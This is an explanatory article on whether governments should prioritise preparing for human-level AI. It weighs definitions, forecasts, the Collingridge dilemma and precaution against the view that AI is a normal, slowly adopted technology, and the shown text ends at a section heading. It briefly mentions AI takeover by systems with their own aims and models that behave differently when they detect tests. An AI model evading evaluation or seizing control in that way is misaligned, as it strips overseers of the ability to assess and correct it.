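# Whether governments should treat human-level AI as a priority: jobs, enforcement and social change in long-range forecasts

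## What human-level AI and anticipatory governance mean

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Governments disagree about how much attention, money and legal power to give it before its effects are plain. They disagree partly about when such AI will come, what it will do to jobs and whether anyone can enforce rules on it. Some of the disagreement is also about terms, because people who argue over "AGI" or "transformative AI" often have different events in mind, and a policy that suits one event may be useless for another.

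### Human-level AI and AGI

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists a dozen names for AI of roughly this kind, from "strong AI" to "superhuman general purpose AI". Companies mostly say artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI by its output, as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many fields, at least as well as people. *A Definition of AGI* instead uses a psychological test, in which a system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured against a standard theory of human cognitive abilities.

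Even two co-founders of Google DeepMind set different standards for AGI. Shane Legg separates "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects three to six years between them, The Decoder reported. Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity, a standard much closer to Legg's full AGI (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" could therefore start years earlier or later depending on whose definition a court used.

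More evidence about what AI systems can do will not settle whether they count as human-level AI. In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), researchers largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. The paper also argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition that fits their own plans. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

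Surveys of researchers need more precise wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than human-level AI because "every task" includes plumbing as well as accountancy. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

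As defined, the two milestones are nearly the same, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Yet respondents put full automation of labour about seventy years later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know the cause. Respondents may not have thought of manual work until the question named occupations. Considering jobs such as truck driver and surgeon first may have made them more cautious, or they may have counted the time needed for adoption, although they were instructed not to. Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. The survey's wording rules out that reading, so neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

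Firms don't always adopt a technology as soon as it can do a job. If a model could keep a company's books better and more cheaply than its accountants, the company might still wait years to use it because its auditors object, its records are disorganized, or nobody knows who is liable for a mistake. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and institutions "diffusion". Sarma and colleagues therefore treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as stages that may run on different timelines.

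### Transformative AI

Some writers prefer to define advanced AI by its effects on the world. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at a philanthropic foundation, proposed defining transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A system could meet this definition without resembling a human mind.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this and rival definitions too vague, because people call both electricity and a new banking tool "transformative". They start from "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would very likely kill large numbers of people. They then divide such change into three levels by how many parts of life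 it touches and how extreme it is.

| Level | What changes | Historical parallel | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector, irreversibly | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Mass surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, usually with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; automated decision-making |
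| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's transformative AI is the bottom row, and that is the usual sense of the term in arguments about policy.

Transformation can come before human-level AI. Governments could permanently change policing by using existing surveillance tools much more widely, with no further technical advance. Even the radical level of transformation might come from many separate services that together do most jobs, though none is a general intelligence. Human-level AI could also come before transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that some people will doubt whether human-level AI alone would match the Industrial Revolution, and slow diffusion would be one reason for that doubt.

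The levels need not arrive in sequence either. Nuclear weapons transformed war but did not lead, at least directly, to broader change. A sudden technical advance might also produce radical change without any smaller change first, and a government waiting for such a warning would act too late. One weakness of the scheme is that all three definitions depend on a technology's *potential* to cause irreversible change, so assigning a system to a level already requires a forecast.

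### Acting before the effects are known

The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is the standard name for the difficulty of governing a new technology. People can steer a technology early on, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they know the harms, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes the short version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harms are well known, but change is difficult because whole economies depend on the car.

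Collingridge gave up on early prediction and looked for decisions that are easy to correct, where people find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. In practice that means keeping several technical options open. It also means preferring systems of many small units to a few huge ones, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Croy objected that correctability costs money, and someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot judge how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy's answer was that ignorance is seldom total. By 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars, because they had experience of something similar. Much of the disagreement over human-level AI is about whether it is closer to petrol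 cars in 1908 or electric cars in 1990.

In anticipatory governance, a government or a whole society tries to cope with the dilemma by building foresight, institutions and legal powers for a technology before it knows the effects. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, describes a capacity spread through society to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight, engagement with the public, and integration, which means bringing social questions into the research itself. Guston's example is the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the United States' research programme on materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that the exercise made its organisers complicit in the scientists'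 overconfidence. The first objection applies rather well to AGI, but the second applies less well because so many people already use AI.

Leon Fuerth, once national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, used "anticipatory governance" in a more administrative sense. In *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, Fuerth and Faber (2012) wanted the White House to tie the study of alternative futures directly to policy-making, manage problems across departments, and keep comparing a policy's results with what its designers had expected. They chose measures that a president could adopt without new legislation or extra staff. Applied to AI, that comparison might include setting conditions in advance for revisiting a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates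 more than half of AI research. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, uses "anticipatory" more broadly still, for steering that starts before a system is in use and runs from investment through to social effects.

The precautionary principle is a rule about evidence that grew out of German air-pollution law in the 1970s. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, contains the best-known version, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The usual example of success is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1974 scientists suggested that CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the layer. Some countries began to restrict them in 1977, and the Montreal Protocol of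 1987 provided for phasing out the substances responsible.

*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a research paper for the European Parliament, sets out three readings of the principle. On the minimal reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction. On the median one, uncertainty justifies action even before anyone has fully established cause and effect. On the maximal one, uncertainty requires regulation until someone has proved that there is no hazard. Critics who call the principle a brake on progress mostly attack the maximal reading, while its defenders mostly defend the minimal one, so the two sides are often arguing about different versions. For human-level AI, the minimal reading would only stop ministers from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, while the maximal one could keep a model off the market until its developer had proved it harmless.

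European Union practice is closer to the modest end. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities must first identify a possible harm, evaluate the available science and establish how uncertain it is. Their measures must be proportionate and open to review. They may make a producer prove that a product is safe, but only case by case. The principle mainly covers health, consumer safety and the environment, so a government that invoked it over mass unemployment would be stretching its scope.

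### What "priority" and "enforcement" can mean

A government can make human-level AI a priority in several ways. The smallest commitment is attention, where ministers ask for briefings and officials include the subject in their contingency plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for American agencies, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. A firmer commitment is a budget, for instance for paying public employees who can test the most capable models. A government can also create legal powers, such as the power to demand information from developers or stop a release. These may cost the treasury little, but they bind companies. Finally, it can put human-level AI ahead of other AI problems. A regulator with one free team would then assign it to preparing for human-level AI and leave a complaint about a biased hiring system to wait.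 Someone can consistently support the briefings and reject this ranking.

"Policy enforcement" can mean enforcing rules on AI or using AI to enforce other rules. The first depends on whether a state can find out what a developer has built, check that the developer ran the required tests, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. The second includes using software to look for tax fraud or traffic offences. The usual worry about the first is that the state will be too weak, whereas the second may make it too strong. The surveillance that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place on their lowest level of transformation is enforcement of the second kind.

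### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does research that experts recently considered out of reach. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. They also helped produce proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and candidate theories in fundamental physics. A 16-year-old solved several other conjectures with an AI pipeline on a laptop. AI also does part of the leading laboratories' own research. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI had already described a new model in February as "instrumental in creating itself". AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar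 environments without instructions, when run with the standard software around it. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. According to VentureBeat, people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. That is also intellectual work, so human-level AI has not arrived on a strict definition, but it is much harder to say whether it has on a looser one, such as Legg's minimal AGI.

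### Four positions

Some people think human-level AI may come so soon, and change so much, that governments must make preparing for it a priority now, before the evidence is complete. Others see AI as a normal technology and expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, giving existing institutions time to adapt. A third group wants governments to focus their limited attention and legal power on the damage AI is already doing. A fourth would build up the state's information, staff and legal authority now and hold back most substantive rules until officials know more.

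## The case for making human-level AI a priority now

People who want governments to prepare for human-level AI before the evidence is complete do not need to know when it will arrive. Their argument resembles the case for flood defences, and it has five premises:

1. The stakes are very large, because AI of this kind could change wealth, military power and politics as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
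2. The chance that it will come within a couple of decades is not small.
3. Governments take years to build the institutions that would have to deal with it, such as regulators and treaties.
4. Some of the important choices close early, before human-level AI exists.
5. Few people are working on the problem, so extra effort should achieve more than it would in a crowded field.

If all five hold, a government that waits for proof will probably start too late. The case is much weaker if any one of them fails. For example, a government that could set up a competent regulator in a month would have time to wait, however large the stakes.

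### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, made an early full version of the argument in *AI Governance* (2018). He wrote that the consequences of AI might "dwarf other global concerns" while scholars paid the subject almost no attention. He described four routes to catastrophe. Rulers could use lie detection, autonomous weapons and constant monitoring to make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow. A great power might start a war because AI made a decisive first strike seem possible. A laboratory might build superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values. Even without these, competition might force everyone to keep giving up things they care about to keep pace.

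Dafoe treats all four as externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. The victims include foreigners and people not yet born, who have no say in what a laboratory does. This helps explain why the problem might stay neglected even after people had heard of it.

Dafoe put the chance of a transformation on this scale at roughly 10% within a decade and 25% within two. These figures may be too low, because they came from a survey question about machines that outperform people at every task, which is a higher bar than transformative AI. Dafoe also warned that the respondents had no known record of good forecasting.

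The agenda asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory expects a breakthrough. With a big push, it could have superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research within six to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to build them safely. Dafoe wanted people to prepare for that moment, and wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, that solutions were needed by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". Even insiders may not see the deadline coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers built their aeroplane. But one could find as many examples of inventors who promised too much too soon.

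Of the five premises, the claim that the field is neglected is now the most outdated. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe counted "almost a dozen" people working on AI governance at the Oxford centre, and the centre's annual report (GovAI, 2018) described the field as "in its infancy". By contrast, more than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The claim now holds mainly for narrower subjects, such as what legal protection an AI system should have if it turns out to be conscious.

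### A century of change in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse later made speed central to the argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far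 more risks".

The acceleration matters because AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up committees. It would make no difference if people also thought and talked ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine as an example of slow decision-making. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on emergency approval almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

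The forecast comes from a simple model of research. The growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.75, divided by the existing level of technology raised to the power 2.4. Because the first exponent is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. The second exponent reflects that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. With these exponents, making technology advance ten times as fast would take about 22 times the research effort, and the effort would then have to keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a 1,000-fold increase in effort would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. They calculate that if current trends continued for a decade after AI matched human researchers, AI's research capacity would grow at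 least ten-billion-fold, even if developers stopped adding computing power.

That huge margin depends on how they treat physical work. Their formula lets extra thinking make up for a shortage of laboratories, with diminishing returns. But if a field cannot advance without a ten-year clinical trial, more thinking may help very little. They accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics and computer science. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which fits that pattern because a proof needs no laboratory.

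MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems of such a period "grand challenges". A development qualifies only if it could change the value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between human extinction and the best civilisation people could build together. Nobody can measure that, so they have to judge which developments qualify.

| Grand challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Systems with aims of their own disempower the people who are trying to control them |
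| Highly destructive technologies | Someone releases an engineered pathogen or a swarm of insect-sized drones |
| Concentration of power | A ruler with an automated army no longer depends on the loyalty of soldiers |
| Lock-in of values | A regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with copies of one perfectly loyal model |
| AI agents and digital minds | Courts must decide who pays for an agent's mistakes, and whether some AI systems have rights |
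| Space governance | The first country to exploit resources beyond Earth turns a brief lead into a lasting one |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that cut corners on safety outgrow those that do not |
| Epistemic disruption | AI argues persuasively for falsehoods, and people stop trusting good arguments too |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth reaches everyone, or only a few owners |
| Unknown unknowns | Problems appear that nobody has yet imagined |

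Many of these are not really about AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

### Problems that cannot wait for better AI

Someone could accept all this and still want governments to work only on alignment, which means making sure that advanced AI reliably does what people intend. On this view, the other problems hardly matter if alignment fails, and governments can ask the AI to solve them if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They think searching by hand for new drugs makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they see little value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology.

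Some challenges will arise before AI can help with them. A president or the head of a company might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More capable AI would not fix this later, because the same people would control it.

In other cases, governments must act long before the danger arrives if they are to prevent it, partly because early decisions set precedents. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many drones they build in the 2030s. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements by about 2027.

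Governments also have reason to start now because countries spend years negotiating treaties, and ministers need time to learn enough about a subject to judge the advice they receive. Politicians and chief executives also stay in their jobs for years, so those who take office shortly before human-level AI arrives will probably have to deal with it.

The last cause involves what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules before they know who will benefit. Neither the United States nor China yet knows which will lead. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so they have a reason to promise to share. Once one of them has won, that reason disappears. The argument is attractive, but the winner would have to keep its promise just when it stood to gain from breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises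 are very hard to make credible, and hope that AI can help.

Supporters of making human-level AI a priority now also want governments to get useful AI sooner. Officials who handle sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best public models in 2025. A government's own procurement rules might therefore prevent it from using excellent advice during a crisis.

### The evidence dilemma

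Acting early also has risks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma": measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI's abilities leap suddenly. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues are blunter, and think early action can entrench ineffective measures or do harm. This dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but the more immediate worry here is that collecting evidence takes longer than building the next system.

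MacAskill and Moorhouse use the dilemma to argue for preparing now. They write that it is too late to buy home insurance when smoke is already creeping under the kitchen door. This analogy covers only half of the dilemma, because an insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year and can set a fair price. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so a government could easily spend too much on the wrong policy.

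In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but they think waiting for conclusive evidence is unacceptable where the harm could be severe. They therefore work on some risks now and defer others until they know more about the relevant capabilities. They think deferral is safer because AI does not usually make large jumps in ability when developers steadily increase computing power and other inputs. But steady progress can still be fast. If AI accelerates AI research, a government might have only months to respond, even if it foresaw every step.

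Agreeing on a trigger in advance is one way to soften the dilemma. A developer might commit to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid surge in AI's total intellectual power, and suggest treating one as under way once AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A trigger requires little if it is never reached, but it depends on good tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. The evidence also dates quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update the first report early because a yearly edition could not keep up.

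### Objections to the argument

Critics object that this reasoning could justify attention to any speculative risk, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe and attach a modest probability to it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of AGI risk are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people only under implausible assumptions about growth. A later version of the paper mentions the alternative of concentrating on better-evidenced problems, such as bias, lack of transparency and distortions in the labour market.

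Defenders reply that predictions can count as evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. The comparison somewhat overstates how well we can predict the effects of advanced AI, since physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has one for advanced AI.

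To justify making human-level AI a priority, defenders must show not only that a disaster is imaginable, but that there is an appreciable chance of one and that early work would help. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes MacAskill as suggesting a 1% to 40% chance of AI takeover. That range is too wide to be much help to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend, but people normally ignore a disaster only when its odds are far below 1%.

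In a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that they would expect the compressed century even without AI that improves itself. This answers only part of Thorstad's criticism, because they still assume very rapid growth in AI's research capacity. The criticism is strongest against measures that take a lot of resources, such as moving a regulator's whole team away from work on biased hiring systems.

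Another objection is that early rules may lock in errors. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that early design choices can last for decades, and conclude that policymakers should consider safety from the start. But the same history suggests that early mistakes will last too, so a space treaty that goes unchanged for sixty years is a success only if its drafters got it right.

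Reasonable rules for AI can become outdated, as recent advances have already shown. Some proposals cover a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power, most of it in training. Developers then found that they could greatly improve a trained model by letting it compute for longer before answering. The computing power needed to build a model of a given ability also fell. A fixed threshold could therefore miss models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

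Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan to revise such thresholds, and to replace the measure itself if necessary. Casper and colleagues add that the harm from a badly chosen threshold depends on what it is used for. If it only decides who must register a model with the government, some firms will have unnecessary paperwork. If it decides which models firms may release, it could keep a useful medical system off the market.

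Attention does not guarantee good policy either. A minister who accepts everything Dafoe wrote about military power might try to win the AI race, and Dafoe thought racing would make badly aligned systems much more likely. Measures against one danger can also worsen another. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that merging all work on AGI into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it could also give a few people enormous power. Giving AI systems legal rights might leave them with less reason to seize power but rule out some methods of aligning them.

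Their answer is to study the challenges together and favour measures that improve decisions generally, such as better forecasting tools and more expert officials. This is sensible, although it assumes that governments will listen to the experts. In conference slides also titled *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe explained that people can attend to a technological risk without thinking that disaster is probable or that the technology is bad on balance, as long as they believe that attention could reduce the risk. That belief is a sixth premise, and it needs its own evidence, because large stakes and short deadlines make good policy more valuable but don't make governments any better at producing it.

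### From attention to regulation

The argument is a much stronger case for attention than for regulation. Dafoe's agenda was mainly a call for research. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and Bommasani and colleagues neither support nor oppose any particular bill. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that much of the preparation they want would cost little if the intelligence explosion never came. A government could justify training officials to use AI, or developing expertise in neglected areas such as space law, without a precise forecast.

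A binding rule needs a stronger justification. Its advocates have to show that it would reduce the harm and that this benefit would outweigh the loss from delaying useful products, and explain what happens if other countries don't adopt it. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour some binding rules, including compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities before a developer releases a model. But they acknowledge that without international agreement, such rules might simply give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

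Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about the process developers must follow. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a compulsory nutrition label is the second. They argue that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because the label produces information. For AI, the equivalent of a label would be requiring developers to register their most capable models and report serious incidents. Some companies fear that this information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were necessary.

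## The case against a special priority: slow adoption and present harms

Critics of a special priority for human-level AI make two independent arguments. Some expect AI to change society over decades, which would give existing institutions time to adjust. Others think talk about human-level AI is already harmful because it draws attention and money away from people whom AI harms now and suits the companies that build AI. Someone who accepts only the second argument might expect human-level AI within three years and still want regulators to deal with biased hiring systems first.

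### AI as a normal technology

The fullest statement of the first view is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a powerful tool rather than something like a new species, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly.

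Their reason is that a technology goes through several stages before it changes an economy, and something different slows each one. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, set out four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for models) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
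| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals doing realistic work | Systems that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning to use the product; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

Their main historical example is electricity, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but for nearly forty years electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected the machines to the shafts. Owners had to put each machine where a shaft could reach it. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced only the engine, so they gained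 little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the whole factory around the flow of production. They also had to reorganise the work, give workers more freedom to make decisions, and hire and train people differently. Firms had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

An insurance company that gives its claims staff a chatbot may be like the owner who only replaced the engine. The staff write letters faster, but a claim still waits two weeks for a doctor's report and a manager's signature. To gain much more, the company would have to redesign how it handles claims, and perhaps persuade a regulator to accept the new procedure.

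Firms and public bodies adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases doctors had already spotted.

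Even a very capable system may have to learn slowly if its errors have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think benchmarks are a poor guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. The legal tasks that are easiest to grade, such as sorting requests by area of law, would change the profession least if AI took them over. Preparing a court filing matters much more, but it is harder to grade because it has no single correct answer. This criticism is weaker in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof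 of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which is mathematical research itself rather than a test meant to predict research ability.

Radiology is the best-known case of a prediction that confused tasks with jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to an article in Prospect.

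The usual adoption figures can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The September guide distinguishes deployment, when a company gives its customers a new ability, from diffusion, when people change how they work. OpenAI could offer hundreds of millions of people a model that reasons before it answers, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

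### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a superintelligence that escapes human control. They think the important question is how much power a system has to change its surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the climate because of better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the right comparison is between AI alone and people who work with AI.

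In chess, a person working with a computer can now hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. In forecasting elections, for instance, chance limits accuracy, and they believe trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

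These predictions could be proven wrong, which is a strength. But comparing AI with "people who use AI" can hide a large change. If a model does 99% of the work on a contract and a lawyer approves it without reading it, the result still counts as the work of a person with a tool, although the person has added almost nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor look to methods of control between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve every action. Engineers can install circuit breakers, which stop a system when it passes a safety limit, and can give a system only the files and permissions its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. They think firms will mostly do this unprompted because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

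Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show when the market is likely to make companies careful. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies had much less reason to be careful, because it is very hard to prove that a particular feed harmed someone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will be more like social media, and want regulators to step in where the market fails.

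### Why drastic measures could do harm

If AI is a normal technology, some measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. Suppose a government licensed only three companies to build the most capable models. It could monitor them fairly easily, but they would gain enormous market power, only their employees could study the models closely, and a flaw in one model would affect every product that relied on it. Worms spread widely among Windows computers in the 2000s for much the same reason.

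Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments aim for resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. Many of the measures they list would help in any future, including early-warning systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That readiness offers limited protection with open models, because nobody can recall one once people have downloaded it.

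"AI as Normal Technology" treats a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. But the astronomers knew what to measure and had seven years to do it. Governments cannot be sure of either with AI, so supporters of early preparation are unwilling to wait for the research.

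In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the economy slowly, but thought its risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons were unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a factory or wait for a regulator. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

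They think it can, because defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses in their own systems first. They also doubt that restrictions would last, because rivals can match the best AI models within months. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. And governments have overreached before. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and online banking now depends on encryption.

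A delay of a few months is still valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a delay could help, but want governments to put resilience first. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, schools and small businesses to act together, and they admit that the American federal government is bad at organising this. That weakens their advice, since a government that cannot build resilience may have to fall back on delay, even though it is a cruder policy.

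### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

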